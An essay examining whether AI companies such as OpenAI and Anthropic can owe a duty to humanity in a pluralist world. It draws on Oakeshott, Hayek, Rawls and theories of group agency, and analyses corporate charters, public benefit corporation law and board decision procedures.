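# Can an organisation owe duties to humanity when people share no common purpose?

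## What it means to say that an organisation owes a duty to humanity

A duty to humanity, as organisations use the phrase, is an obligation to act for the good of people everywhere, not only for owners, members, customers or one country. Two frontier AI developers, companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, describe their obligations in roughly this way. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, adopted a Charter in 2018 that includes the sentence "Our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity." Anthropic, the maker of Claude, wrote a related aim into its certificate of incorporation, the founding document that a company files with the state. CNA's *What is a public benefit corporation, the Anthropic legal structure?* quotes the May 2026 version, in which the company's purpose is "to responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI for the long term benefit of humanity".

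OpenAI's formula makes humanity the party to whom the company owes something, whereas Anthropic's makes humanity's benefit the company's purpose. An organisation can have such a purpose without owing anybody anything. A foundation that plants trees for future hikers, for example, does not thereby owe the hikers anything. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) found that Anthropic's 2021 certificate referred to the "cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity", while every later version up to 2024 used the wider phrase about long-term benefit.

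OpenAI's Charter says the company's mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which it means highly autonomous systems that do most economically valuable work better than people, benefits everyone. It commits the company to use any influence it gains over AGI to that end, to avoid uses that harm humanity or unduly concentrate power, and to minimise conflicts of interest among its staff and backers. When OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, Delaware's Attorney General made it a condition that the new company carry out its mission by the Charter's principles (Delaware News, 2025). *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), a newer statement by the chief executive, repeats the mission but leaves out the Charter's sentence about a fiduciary duty.

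### The objection from disagreement

Serving a group means serving something the group wants, and there is no one thing that all of humanity wants. An organisation that claims a duty to humanity can therefore serve only its own opinion of what humanity ought to want. This does not count as a duty, because the organisation makes up its content as it goes along.

Lawyers and journalists have raised much the same worry on practical grounds. Latsonas (2026), in *The Punctilio of Humanity*, finds it hard to see how a duty as broad as OpenAI's could constrain the company. Experts interviewed by the Associated Press thought Anthropic had kept wide leeway to decide how to measure its benefit to society (*Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, Boston 25 News). One of them, Sarah Kreps of Cornell University, described a Silicon Valley echo chamber whose members sincerely believe their work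 is good for humanity and may never ask how anyone would check.

People also disagree about the project itself, as well as how to share its benefits. Dorff and Whitmer (2025), in *OpenAI Must Remain Accountable to the Public and its Charitable Purpose*, point out that experts dispute what AGI is, whether anyone can achieve it and whether anyone should try. Someone who thinks nobody should build AGI will not feel well served by a promise to build it for everyone's benefit.

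The first step of the argument is probably its weak point. A paediatrician who vaccinates an infant serves the infant because vaccination is good for it, even though the infant has no wishes about the matter. If an organisation can likewise serve what is good for people, it doesn't need to find a common wish. But somebody must then judge what is good for people, and people disagree about that too, so the objector can restate the argument in those terms and it will be almost as strong.

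### Duties, fiduciaries and companies

A duty is something its bearer must do whether or not they want to. If a man plans to run a marathon and then gives up, he has only changed his mind, but if he promised a sponsor that he would run, he has done something wrong. His duty to the sponsor is a directed duty, which means it is owed to someone in particular. Breaching a directed duty wrongs that person, who may have a claim to its performance. The sponsor can complain, insist that he run, or release him from the promise. Other duties seem not to be owed to anyone in particular. Someone who inherits a medieval manuscript perhaps ought not to burn it, though it is hard to say whom they would wrong by doing so.

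Legislatures, courts and contracts create legal duties, and a court can attach consequences to a breach. Moral duties rest on reasons that hold with or without a statute. The two overlap a good deal, but a company's public promises often create moral duties without creating legal ones. Latsonas gives the example of a friend who lectures everyone for years on the evils of meat and then orders a steak. The others may think less of him, but no court will hear their complaint. Similarly, OpenAI promises in its Charter to stop competing with, and start assisting, any safety-conscious project with compatible values that comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does. Not For Private Gain, a group of campaigners, welcomed this promise in its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), but warned that it would legally bind the new company only if it were included in the certificate of incorporation,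 and the certificate does not include it.

The word "fiduciary" makes OpenAI's sentence sound legal. A fiduciary is a person or body with discretionary power that it must use for another's interests or for a set purpose, not for its own gain. Trustees, guardians, lawyers and company directors are the usual examples. Latsonas describes an often-quoted American case, *Meinhard v. Salmon*, in which Meinhard and Salmon had invested together in the lease of a New York property. As the lease ran out, the landlord offered Salmon a new and more valuable deal, and he took it without telling Meinhard. The court held that Salmon should have disclosed the offer and let his partner share in it, and Judge Benjamin Cardozo wrote of a "punctilio of an honor the most sensitive". But Meinhard was one man with a claim to a share in one opportunity, whereas a duty to humanity would be owed to eight billion people,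 many of whom have never dealt with OpenAI.

Organisations make their binding decisions through a governing body, usually a board of directors or trustees, which also appoints the chief executive. In an ordinary company, the board answers to the shareholders, the people and funds that own parts of the company and hope to profit from them. Shareholders elect the directors and can remove or sue them. Anthropic acknowledges in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, an account of its own governance, that all these powers push directors to put shareholders' financial interests first.

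A charity has no shareholders, and nobody may keep its surplus. Latsonas compares it to a woman who cycles the length of Japan to raise money for a threatened library and may deduct the costs of the trip but keep nothing else. Donors and intended beneficiaries generally cannot sue to enforce a charity's duties. In the United States, enforcement is mainly the responsibility of the state attorney general, the state's chief law officer. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit of this kind, and the nonprofit still appoints the directors of the company beneath it. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI, the nonprofit's board owes fiduciary duties to the nonprofit, to its mission and to its "public beneficiaries". This is probably the closest that OpenAI's legal arrangements come to the Charter's sentence.

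A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' returns, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and a public benefit that the company chooses. Delaware, the legal home of most large American companies, created the form in 2013. OpenAI's operating company and Anthropic are both PBCs, and Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its sale of shares to the public, includes this duty in its opening pages. The duty has some legal force. In July 2026, a Delaware judge gave the first ruling on it, holding that directors who sell control of a PBC must weigh all three interests, not only the price, as Simmerman, Greecher and colleagues (2026) report in *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations*. Yet under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit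 Corporations* subchapter, directors owe no duty to any person on account of that person's interest in the public benefit. A PBC can therefore have the benefit of humanity as its legal purpose without its directors owing anyone a duty on that basis.

### The parts of a duty

"Our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity" is a sentence of seven words, and at least six different matters are folded into it.

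- The bearer is whoever has the duty. In OpenAI's case this might be the company, the nonprofit above it, each director or the whole staff.
- The ground is whatever gives the bearer the duty, such as a promise, a legal form, money accepted on certain terms, or power over other people's lives.
- The object is the party to whom the bearer owes the duty, if there is one.
- The content is what the bearer must do or leave undone.
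- Binding force is what obliges a governing body to treat the duty as settling its decisions, even when some or all of its members would prefer something else.
- Enforcement is the business of calling the bearer to account: who may do it, before whom, and with what result. The legal right to bring a claim before a court is called standing.

It is tempting to treat lack of consensus as a single defect that runs through all six. An everyday case suggests otherwise.

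Suppose that a charitable trust runs the only hospital in a town, and its deed commits it to caring for the town's sick. The residents are Catholics, Muslims, Pentecostals and people of no religion. They vote for opposed parties and disagree about abortion, assisted dying and taxes. They have no shared ends, meaning substantive goals that they all hold and pursue together as members of the town, but few people would conclude that the hospital owes the town nothing. The town is in this respect a small pluralist polity, a society whose members live under common rules and institutions without sharing ends. Michael Oakeshott and John Rawls tried to describe this condition for whole states.

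The trust can bear a duty because it has a deed, a bank account and a board that votes. Its trustees must all accept a procedure, but they don't need to share a faith, and the trust can exist even if the residents agree on nothing. It owes the duty because it took donations on stated terms and because sick people now rely on it, having nowhere else to go. Both facts remain true however much the town disagrees about religion or tax.

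It is harder to say who the duty is owed to. A surgeon who operates without consent plainly wrongs the patient. It is much less clear whether the trust can also wrong "the town", over and above the people in it, or whether a healthy resident who never goes near the hospital has a claim against it. Some of this puzzle would remain even if every resident belonged to the same church, because it concerns what sort of thing a town is. But the puzzle would be easier if the residents formed a single congregation with leaders who could speak for it, so agreement has some relevance.

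Disagreement matters most for the content of the duty, though some of that content is undisputed. Nearly everyone wants the hospital to set broken legs, contain infections and keep the lights on in the operating theatre. A Jehovah's Witness who refuses blood for herself can still let the hospital stock it for others. But the trustees must also decide whether to perform abortions, whether to help dying patients end their lives, and whether a large bequest should go to the maternity ward or the hospice, and no reading of "the care of the sick" will satisfy everyone on those questions.

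A trustee who would rather spend the money on missionary work is still bound by the deed, because she took office on its terms. Even if most of her colleagues agreed with her, the diversion would be improper. People with opposed convictions often accept common standards in this way, for instance on juries. Where the deed doesn't settle a dispute, the trustees fall back on their own views or on a vote, and the duty constrains them less. A judge hearing a complaint against the trust likewise need not share anyone's religion, but the duty must be definite enough to test.

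An objector might answer that a duty's content matters most, since asking who must perform the duty, or who can sue over it, is pointless if it requires nothing in particular. That is right, but the objection succeeds only if the duty has no content, and the town's quarrels show only that the content is incomplete. How much of that content survives the move from a town to the whole species is open to argument, and "care of the sick" is much more definite than "the long term benefit of humanity". Humanity also differs from the town in a way that has little to do with purposes. It has no institutions with reach comparable to the legislature and courts above the town, whose decisions residents mostly accept even when they lose.

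### Agreement on ends, on rules and on who decides

People can agree on ends, on rules or on who decides, and those who say there is "no consensus" seldom specify which they mean. Agreeing on ends means agreeing on what to aim at, such as whether medicine should always try to prolong life. Agreeing on rules means agreeing on how to behave while aims differ. For example, surgeons ask for consent, and emergency departments treat the sickest patients first, regardless of political party. Agreeing on who decides means agreeing on who has the final say when the rules don't settle a question, such as the trustees, a court or the voters.

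People can agree about ends, about rules, or about who decides without agreeing about the other two. Two companies in a lawsuit want opposite results but accept the same judge. The members of a campaign may all want the same law but disagree about who should lead them. They are still a community with shared ends, meaning a group whose members have a goal in common. The hospital functions with a good deal of agreement about rules and who decides, but very little about ends.

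The AI developers' mission statements read like declarations of a shared purpose, but several of the commitments around them do not. OpenAI's promise to avoid uses of AI that concentrate power unduly is closer to a rule, and people with opposed aims could all want it, since each has reason to fear that someone else would get the power. Dorff and Whitmer asked OpenAI to define in the new company's certificate what it means for AGI to benefit all of humanity. That would have supplied a public rule for people who don't agree on a purpose. The mission clause that the company filed in October 2025, as CNA quotes it, adds only that the work includes conducting or funding AI research.

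The companies have no settled position on who decides. Delaware law lets the directors of a public benefit corporation decide, within wide limits, how to balance competing interests. Altman accepts that people have different needs, and he wants key decisions about AI to come from democratic processes and not from AI labs alone. OpenAI wrote in *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, that how far superintelligence (AI well beyond human ability) should exceed human intelligence is a question for society, but it named no body that could give society's answer. For now OpenAI makes such decisions itself. By its own account, it paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models in September 2026 to work on safety and security, without knowing whether other labs were holding themselves to comparable standards.

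## Societies with shared ends and societies without them

The members of a chess club share a purpose, and the club would soon dissolve if they all lost interest in chess. The residents of Belgium share no such purpose, yet they live under the same contract law, pay into the same pension system and mostly obey the same traffic laws. Several twentieth-century philosophers built theories of politics on this contrast. They used different terms and held different political views, but they all thought that people without shared ends could still have substantial duties to one another.

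### Joined by a purpose or by rules

The English philosopher Michael Oakeshott (1901–1990) gave the contrast its best-known form in *On Human Conduct* (1975). He calls a group of people an enterprise association, such as a business partnership or a school, when they are "in agreement upon a purpose to pursue", a phrase that Liberty Matters' *Understanding Oakeshott* identifies as his definition. Enterprises also have rules, but those rules serve the shared purpose. A fishing crew that finds a better way to divide the night watches should change its rota, because the rota exists to help the crew catch fish.

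A civil association has no purpose of its own. Its members belong together because they recognise the authority of the same laws, including laws they would have voted against. The laws set conditions on how people act, but people choose for themselves what to do. Oakeshott calls such conditions "adverbial". In his example, discussed by de Jongh (2019) in *Public goods in Michael Oakeshott's 'world of pragmata'*, criminal law forbids killing "murderously" and lighting a fire "arsonically", rather than killing or lighting fires as such. Thomas Hobbes had made a similar point when he compared laws to hedges, which keep travellers on the road but don't determine their destination.

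Oakeshott thought that "peace" and "happiness" were too indeterminate to name a purpose, so neither could be the purpose of a state. A purpose, in his view, is something a person might choose in preference to something else. He thought nobody can want happiness as such, only particular things, such as "to idle in Avignon or to hear Caruso sing".

Oakeshott offered this distinction as a pair of ideal types, not as a way of sorting countries, though Callahan (2025) remarks that he liked binaries and perhaps even needed them. Any actual government raises taxes, keeps records, pays police officers and pursues some policies for their results. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Michael Oakeshott*, he held that every existing state is an ambiguous mixture of the two types.

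The economist Friedrich Hayek arrived at a similar distinction by asking where order comes from. In *The Confusion of Language in Political Thought*, Hayek (1968) used two words from ancient Greek. A *taxis* is an order that somebody arranges, such as a household or a firm, and it always serves a particular end. A *cosmos* is an order that forms out of many people's behaviour without anyone arranging it, as prices do in a market. It has no purpose, although people can use it for many purposes, some of them opposed. Hayek thought his pair matched Oakeshott's, but the match is loose, because a committee can deliberately write laws that prescribe no common goal. Hayek himself allowed that a spontaneous order may rest partly on rules that somebody imposed.

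Colleagues in an enterprise owe one another effort towards their shared goal, so a climber who loses interest halfway up and unties the rope has let down the rest of the team. Citizens in a civil association owe one another obedience to the common laws and respect for each other's freedom under them, but not help with each other's projects. They often help anyway without meaning to, as when a paper mill supplies both sides in an election. Hayek pointed out that people who trade with strangers contribute to ends they know nothing about, and sometimes to ends they would dislike.

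### Members who cannot leave

Oakeshott objected to a state that is itself an enterprise, not to enterprises in general. As de Jongh explains, an enterprise association depends on the freedom to join and to leave, because this freedom preserves what Oakeshott calls the link between belief and conduct. A woman who stops believing in her church's mission can leave it in a way she cannot leave a state, so as long as she stays, what she does as a member expresses something she thinks worth doing.

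Suppose a government makes the glory of God, or a fixed annual rise in productivity, the purpose of the state and organises schooling, work and law around it. A citizen who doesn't share the purpose still has to serve it. Officials in such an enterprise state may excuse her or let her emigrate, but that is a management decision, and they could equally refuse. She has become what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls "a subordinate assigned a role in a purposive project". Her complaint holds even if the purpose is good and nine in ten citizens support it, because she is still forced to serve it.

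A goal-directed state may have any number of laws, but Oakeshott argued in his lectures, in a passage that appears in Law & Liberty, that the rule of law in such a state has "no independent virtue" and is valuable only in relation to the chosen end. On this view, a court that obstructs the production plan is simply a badly designed part of the state.

Every state makes people pay for things they don't want, as when a pacifist's taxes buy tanks. This is a difficulty for Oakeshott, who has to distinguish between coercing people to keep common terms and coercing them to contribute to a project, because some cases don't fit neatly on either side. De Jongh observes that a strict civil association could justify courtrooms and police stations but would struggle to justify a fire brigade. On this reading, Oakeshott accepted that governments must provide some such services, left citizens to argue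 over which ones, and thought the justification for any service would always be imperfect. That seems right, and it suggests that a dissenter has a stronger complaint against some projects than others. The fire brigade costs her some money, whereas a state religion or a national production plan takes over much of what she does all day.

The American philosopher John Rawls began from the same fact about exit, describing the basic structure of society in *The Idea of Public Reason Revisited* (1997) as one "we enter only by birth and exit only by death". In *Political Liberalism* (1993) he had argued that political society is for this reason not an association, since associations have aims and people join them. He also denied that it is a community, by which he meant people united by one comprehensive doctrine, a worldview covering religion, morals and what makes life worth living. People who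 are free to think will end up with many such doctrines. Rawls called this the fact of reasonable pluralism, and he believed that only oppression could end it.

*Public Association as a Domain of Public Reason* disagrees with him on both points. It argues that Catholic parents baptise infants who have no say in the matter, yet nobody concludes that the Church is not an association. It also argues that the citizens of a liberal state do share some ends, such as securing justice and one another's rights. The argument about baptism is the weaker of the two, because the child can leave the Church at twenty. The argument about ends has some merit, since Rawls himself wrote in *Political Liberalism* that citizens of a just society share the aim of supporting just institutions. But this aim is unusual because people can pursue it together while disagreeing about nearly everything else they live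 for.

### What people can agree on instead

Hayek argues in *Law, Legislation and Liberty* that people who want different things can accept the same rules because they often don't know whom a rule will help. He imagines mothers whose children are all desperately ill and who could never agree on which child the doctor should see first. Asked beforehand, they would readily agree that the doctor should follow whatever regular order lets him treat patients most efficiently. Some child will be worse off under this rule than under another, but nobody can say which, and every child has a better chance. People draw lots for the same reason. Hayek compares such rules to the pocket knife a man takes on a walking tour because knives tend to come in handy, even though he foresees no particular use for it.

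For Hayek, the general welfare therefore consists mainly in an order that improves everyone's chances of getting what they are after, not in a sum of satisfactions, which no government could ever find out. He also includes collective goods, services that a supplier can't confine to those who pay, but only where everyone gains more than the goods cost them. He thinks that any attempt to make market incomes fit an ideal of social justice would turn a free society into an organisation, though he allows governments to support people who can't earn a minimum. Oakeshott seems less worried. De Jongh quotes him approving of Hegel's view that governments should reduce great disparities of wealth by regulating industry and, where necessary, relieve the destitute. So the distinction between rules and goals doesn't by itself settle how much a state should do for the poor.

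Hayek's explanation works best when people are partly ignorant of how a rule will affect them, but a landowner considering a land tax knows exactly how it will affect her. Rawls is more helpful in this case because he relies on what people owe one another, not on their uncertainty. His criterion of reciprocity requires citizens who propose basic terms of cooperation to think it at least reasonable for others to accept those terms as free and equal persons, and not because they are weak or misled. In 1553 the authorities in Geneva burned Michael Servetus for heresy. Rawls says Servetus could understand why John Calvin wanted him dead, but that understanding a reason is different from being able to accept it. Officials fulfil what Rawls calls a duty of civility when they explain their position on fundamental questions with reasons that meet this test. He insists that this duty is moral, not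 legal, and he doesn't extend it to the internal affairs of churches or universities.

Rawls hoped for an overlapping consensus, in which people support the same conception of justice for different reasons. A Catholic might defend freedom of worship because forced faith is worthless, and an atheist because people need room to find out how they want to live. Rawls distinguished this from a *modus vivendi*, a truce that each side would break if it became strong enough. Catholics and Protestants in sixteenth-century Europe had at best a truce. Rawls thought a truce could grow into a consensus as people came to value the institutions for their own sake. This has happened in some countries, but it is not inevitable.

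In *Law, Morality, and the Relations of States* (1983), Terry Nardin applied Oakeshott's distinction to relations between states. Some states form what he calls purposive associations, such as military alliances and customs unions. All states also belong to a practical association, which consists of common practices such as diplomacy, customary law and keeping treaties. A government that leaves an alliance still has to deal with its neighbours, and even governments that detest each other receive envoys and exchange prisoners. Of these theories, Nardin's comes closest to describing the situation of humanity as a whole, but the members of his practical association are states, not people. Few courts can compel a state to appear before them, and someone whose own government ignores her gains little from the association.

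### The case for a shared good

Critics of these theories doubt that common rules are enough to bind anyone. The Scottish philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre argued in *After Virtue* (1981) that when a government only administers people who share no moral community, it is unclear why they owe it anything. He later compared dying for a modern state to dying for the telephone company, suggesting that providing services isn't a good enough reason to ask people to die.

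Michael Sandel, an American critic of Rawls, made a more specific argument in *Liberalism and the Limits of Justice* (1982). Rawls's difference principle permits inequalities only where they are to the greatest benefit of the worst off, and it treats people's talents, in a sense, as an asset for everyone to share. Sandel argued that this makes talented people a means to the ends of strangers, unless they and those who benefit already belong together in some deeper way.

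Both arguments concern heavy demands, such as giving up one's life or a large part of one's income. People plausibly bear these more willingly for a community they identify with, and perhaps they owe them only there. Neither argument shows that people without a shared good owe one another nothing. In *Justice* (2009), Sandel distinguishes obligations of solidarity, which fellow members owe each other, from natural duties, such as avoiding cruelty, which everyone owes to everyone. A duty to humanity would have to be mostly a natural duty, so it could not require everything that a nation requires of its soldiers.

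Natural-law philosophers hold that some things are good for human beings regardless of what they want. John Finnis, in *Natural Law and Natural Rights* (1980), lists life, knowledge and friendship among them. He defines the common good as a set of conditions that enable the members of a community to attain reasonable objectives for themselves, and he denies that they must all have the same objectives. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Common Good* places him beside Aristotle, who thought that citizens share an interest in one joint activity, much as the members of a university share an interest in a flourishing university life. But Finnis's definition is closer to Hayek's order than to Aristotle's joint activity. Rawls was willing to admit Catholic views of the common good into political argument so long as their defenders put them in terms of political values.

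People on both sides of this disagreement also differ over whether the common good requires citizens to set aside their private interests. Suppose a steelworker has to decide how to vote on import tariffs. On a communal account of the common good, she should set aside her interest as a steelworker and consider her interests as a citizen, such as national security and a productive economy. On a distributive account, steelworkers, car buyers and farmers all keep their competing interests, and the common good is whatever arrangement serves those interests according to a fair principle. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry, Rawls preferred to settle as many questions as possible in the communal way, although his difference principle is the usual model for distributive accounts.

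The communal account is harder to apply to humanity than the distributive one. It relies on a status, like citizenship, that comes before people's private interests, and hardly any such status exists for humanity as a whole. A distributive account needs only a list of the affected groups and a principle for weighing their claims. People dispute the principle, but that is a different problem from having no common life.

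Philosophers in the common good tradition also object to societies in which people attend only to their own affairs. In a country with excellent institutions, judges might rule correctly only because the salary is good. Many philosophers think something would be missing there, partly because incentives tend to fail when it matters most. In 1973 President Richard Nixon ordered his Attorney General, Elliot Richardson, to fire the prosecutor who was investigating him. Richardson resigned instead, which hurt his career somewhat. This is a good argument for having officials who care about common interests, but it doesn't show that the public must share a goal, since Americans in 1973 certainly didn't share one.

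### Whether the duty needs a shared goal

A general-interest duty is a duty to act for the good of everyone affected, rather than for one person, class or faction. A sceptic might argue that nobody in a pluralist society can have such a duty, because acting for the general interest means advancing a goal that everyone shares, and the members of a pluralist society share no goal.

Each of the theories above supplies a counterexample to the first premise. A magistrate who convicts arsonists without asking which party they vote for serves everyone in the district by applying a rule, and she needs no view about what the residents should do with their houses. Hayek's doctor serves all the families by keeping to the agreed order. Under fair terms, an official who refuses to deny a minority its freedom of worship acts for everyone because each person could accept the terms, and the official isn't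 directing them towards a shared end.

Public goods are a slightly different case, because they involve results. De Jongh describes a law that forbids manufacturers to use toxic chemicals. The law applies whether a factory makes stuffed animals or tables, and whatever customers do with them, but it does make the air cleaner. An inspector who takes a bribe from the factory breaches his duty to act for everyone downwind, and it would be odd for him to argue in his defence that those people share no common purpose.

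He might say that clean air is their common purpose. The political theorist Bhikhu Parekh made a related criticism of Oakeshott, arguing that although authority holds a civil association together, the association's conduct is bound to be purposive. Liberty Matters gives a fuller version of this criticism, arguing that Oakeshott understood both "common" and "purpose" too narrowly. Something can be common because many people each need it, like oxygen, or each use it, like a village green. A purpose can also be a function, as sight is the function of an eye. In these senses, a civil association has a common purpose, which is to set the conditions under which people get on with everything else.

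This may well be right about Oakeshott, but the sceptical argument still fails, because it seems convincing only when "goal" changes meaning between its premises. If "goal" means a project that people pursue together, the first premise is false, because the magistrate, the doctor and the inspector serve everyone without a shared project. If "goal" includes anything that people separately need, the second premise is false, because the members of a pluralist polity have many goals in common, such as breathable air.

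The sceptic is still right that a duty resting on rules, public goods and fair terms doesn't license its bearer to pick a vision of the good society and pursue it on everyone's behalf. Hayek complained that rulers have been able to give "the public good" almost any content that suited them, and he proposed tying the phrase to conditions that assist many different aims. The sceptic is also right that there are fewer shared goods than one might suppose. Thakkar (2022), in *Working for the Common Good*, points out that some of the people who pay for a national opera have no interest in it, and that even contract enforcement benefits the rich more than the poor. A governing body that has to choose between the opera and a swimming pool must decide what the general interest requires when people disagree about ends, and pointing to a shared good such as clean air won't settle that.

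Another difficulty is that somebody has to perform the duty. Hayek ridiculed the 1948 Universal Declaration of Human Rights for promising everyone periodic holidays with pay without saying who must provide them. He argued that society couldn't be the provider, because it cannot think or act. His objection now holds only in part, since a 1966 covenant assigned many of these duties to the states that joined it. But that took a treaty with named parties, because the general interest doesn't determine who must serve it.

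### Companies and humanity

A company is an enterprise association. Its investors can sell their shares and its staff can resign, but while they stay they share a purpose, whether profit or a mission. Hayek observed that all deliberate organisation takes place inside a wider order that nobody designed. Humanity belongs to this wider order. It is plainly not an enterprise association, and it is hardly a civil association either, because it has no legislature whose authority everyone recognises. It has only the practices among states that Nardin describes, a great deal of trade, and some moral rules that most people accept.

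The employees of Anthropic may all believe in its stated purpose of benefiting humanity. If so, they are a community with shared ends, and they owe one another loyalty and effort as colleagues. But their agreement doesn't mean that the rest of humanity shares the purpose, so the company's duties to outsiders must have another basis. The most likely sources are those that hold between people who share no project: rules that bind everyone, goods that everyone depends on, and terms that others could reasonably accept.

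Oakeshott's complaint about the enterprise state doesn't automatically apply to companies. A bakery doesn't force anyone to serve its purpose, because its customers can go next door and its critics can ignore it. The complaint is stronger when a company's effects are harder to avoid. If OpenAI succeeds in building AGI, it will change the working lives of people who never opened an account, and they won't be able to opt out. They would be in something like the position of Oakeshott's dissenter, living with the results of a project that other people chose, even though no law had forced them to take part.

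De Jongh's theory allows an exception for emergencies, but it doesn't cover such a company, even if people who work there believe the stakes are too high for these scruples. De Jongh accepts that war or runaway climate change could justify a state in temporarily putting a single goal ahead of its ordinary rules. Governments already have authority over the people they direct, and they can give up the extra powers afterwards. A company has no such authority over the public, and if it declared an emergency, nothing would stop its competitors from declaring their own with different goals.

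## How an organisation comes to bear a duty when its members disagree

A company, unlike Hayek's society, can provide people with paid holidays. It can sign a lease, fall behind with the rent and apologise to the landlord, and people routinely say that it ought to pay. Philosophers disagree about whether such statements are literally true. If they are only shorthand for what the directors and staff ought to do, then "Our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity" has to be restated as a claim about those people before anyone can assess it. If they are literally true, we need to explain how a company can have a duty when its directors disagree about what to do.

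### What an organisation needs in order to have duties

The philosopher Peter French argued in 1979 that a company can be a moral agent because it has an internal decision structure, meaning a chart of who answers to whom and rules for when a person's act counts as the company's. An executive who says over dinner that the firm should buy a rival is only expressing an opinion, but if she says it at a board meeting and enough of her colleagues vote with her, the firm has decided to buy the rival.

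Later philosophers, notably Christian List and Philip Pettit in *Group Agency* (2011), made the conditions more exact. In *Group Responsibility* (2019), List sets three conditions for holding an organisation responsible. It must be an agent that can judge its options to be right or wrong and act on that judgement, have reasonable access to the information it needs to judge them, and control its own choices. His basic idea of agency is undemanding. Even a thermostat just about qualifies, because it registers the temperature, has a target and switches on the heating. But it can't consider whether its target is unfair to the people paying for the gas, whereas a company can consider such questions, provided that somebody there has the job of raising them and the answers can change what the company does.

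A company could therefore fail List's test by being badly organised, which would seem to let it escape responsibility. List proposes that states license powerful organisations in high-stakes settings only if they can show that they have the right procedures. Without such a law, if a company has no way to consider objections, the obvious people to blame are those who designed it that way.

*The Tripartite Model* (Collins 2019) requires even less. A group can have duties if its members belong to a reasonably rational decision procedure that can take moral considerations into account. Members must treat the group's decisions as normally settling what they do, and must carry them out. The decisions must draw on members' input without simply adding up their private decisions. A biology teacher who doubts evolution but teaches it because the state has put it on the curriculum is carrying out the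 state's decision as well as acting herself. Three friends at the beach also qualify if they decide on lunch by talking until nobody objects. They may choose pizza even though none of them wanted it, because each was trying to please the others.

### Three directors and a delay

Suppose an AI company has three directors, who must decide whether to delay the release of a new model. They agree that the company should wait only if the risk is serious and a serious risk requires delay. Director A thinks both conditions are met. B thinks the tests show a serious risk, but that a delay would only let a less careful rival take the market. C believes a company must always wait when the risk is serious, but thinks the tests overstate it.

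| | Is the risk serious? | Does a serious risk require delay? | Should the company delay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Director A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Director B | Yes | No | No |
| Director C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each director is consistent. If the chair puts the delay to a vote, B and C outvote A and the company releases the model. If the chair instead holds a vote on each of the first two questions and bases the decision on the results, the company delays, because A and B carry the first question and A and C carry the second. The same opinions therefore lead the company to opposite decisions, depending on which questions the chair puts to a vote.

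Pettit (2003), in *Groups with Minds of Their Own*, calls this a discursive dilemma. The dilemma generalises a puzzle that the legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager had found in courts with several judges. A board that follows the majority on all three questions will officially hold that the risk is serious, that serious risks require delay, and that it should not delay. List explains that a democratic group cannot be sure of staying consistent if it follows the majority on every one of several connected questions.

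The board could also keep the vote against delay and give up one of the premises. It might withdraw its finding that the risk is serious, or amend its policy on serious risks. The company releases the model either way, but it will have a different position on record when the next model is ready.

The directors may face these questions at different times. Suppose the board adopts the delay policy in March, over B's objection, and accepts in June, over C's objection, that the new model poses a serious risk. The company is then committed to a delay that two of its three directors oppose. Pettit gives the example of a political party that in March rules out tax rises, in June promises more defence spending, and in September has to decide whether to spend more on everything else. If its members vote as they like each time, the party may contradict itself even though none of them does. A group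 can occasionally go back on a commitment, but Pettit argues that nobody will take it seriously if it does so whenever the commitment becomes inconvenient.

A group can even decide on something that all its members oppose. Pettit imagines three workers who own their company and are deciding whether to give up a pay rise to fund protection against electrocution. They will do it if the danger is serious, the protection works and the loss of pay is bearable. Each worker rejects a different condition, so all three oppose the sacrifice, but each condition passes by two votes to one. If they have agreed to go by the votes on the conditions, the chair can announce that the group will give up the rise.

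So a board doesn't need a common view to have a position, as long as its members accept whatever the procedure produces. But members may vote against their own beliefs to get the outcome they want. If B knows that the chair will go by the first two questions, she can get the release she wants by voting that the risk is slight, even though she doesn't believe it. C can do the same by voting against the delay policy. A board can make this harder by writing down, before the tests, which results would count as serious, since a director who then denies the risk has to explain why the threshold no longer applies.

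Pettit's argument concerns groups that pursue a common purpose, but the purpose belongs to the group, and its members may be only weakly committed to it. Pettit allows that people can endorse what a group does just by staying when they could leave or object. One director may have joined to cure diseases and another for the fee. Collins drops the requirement of a common purpose and counts groups without any unified project, so long as their members are committed to the procedure. Collins seems right, at least about duties, because a city council whose members want opposite things for the city can still owe its contractors money.

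### Whether the company is anything besides its people

The business ethicist Manuel Velasquez has opposed the idea of corporate moral responsibility since the early 1980s. He originally argued that an act belongs to whoever formed the intention and carried it out by moving a body they directly control. A company has no body, so everything it does begins with some human being. In *Debunking Corporate Moral Responsibility*, Velasquez (2003) adds that corporations have intentions only in the "as-if" sense in which people say that water wants to run downhill. He also thinks that a core argument for corporate agency rests on an elementary mistake about wholes and parts. A heap of stones can weigh a ton although no stone in it does, but this doesn't mean the heap contains anything besides stones.

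If a group's intention were just the intention of all or most of its members, the workers could not have decided to give up their pay rise. An individualist can reply that they all intended to abide by the result, as two friends do when they toss a coin. This explains the decision without a corporate mind. Pettit's view doesn't require anything mysterious either, since he accepts that two groups whose members had the same judgements, and the same readiness to follow a procedure, would make the same decisions. But an individualist who gives this reply accepts that people can jointly commit themselves to something none of them favours, which is what a divided board needs to be able to do.

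Another objection is that a company can't feel guilt or even notice that it has done wrong. In *Organizations as Wrongdoers* (2023), Collins answers that a manager who recognises the wrong while acting in her role recognises it on the organisation's behalf. This may show only that the manager is aware of the wrong, not the company. Still, if a company's managers notice a wrong, stop it and pay compensation, the company has done most of what people would want a conscience to make it do.

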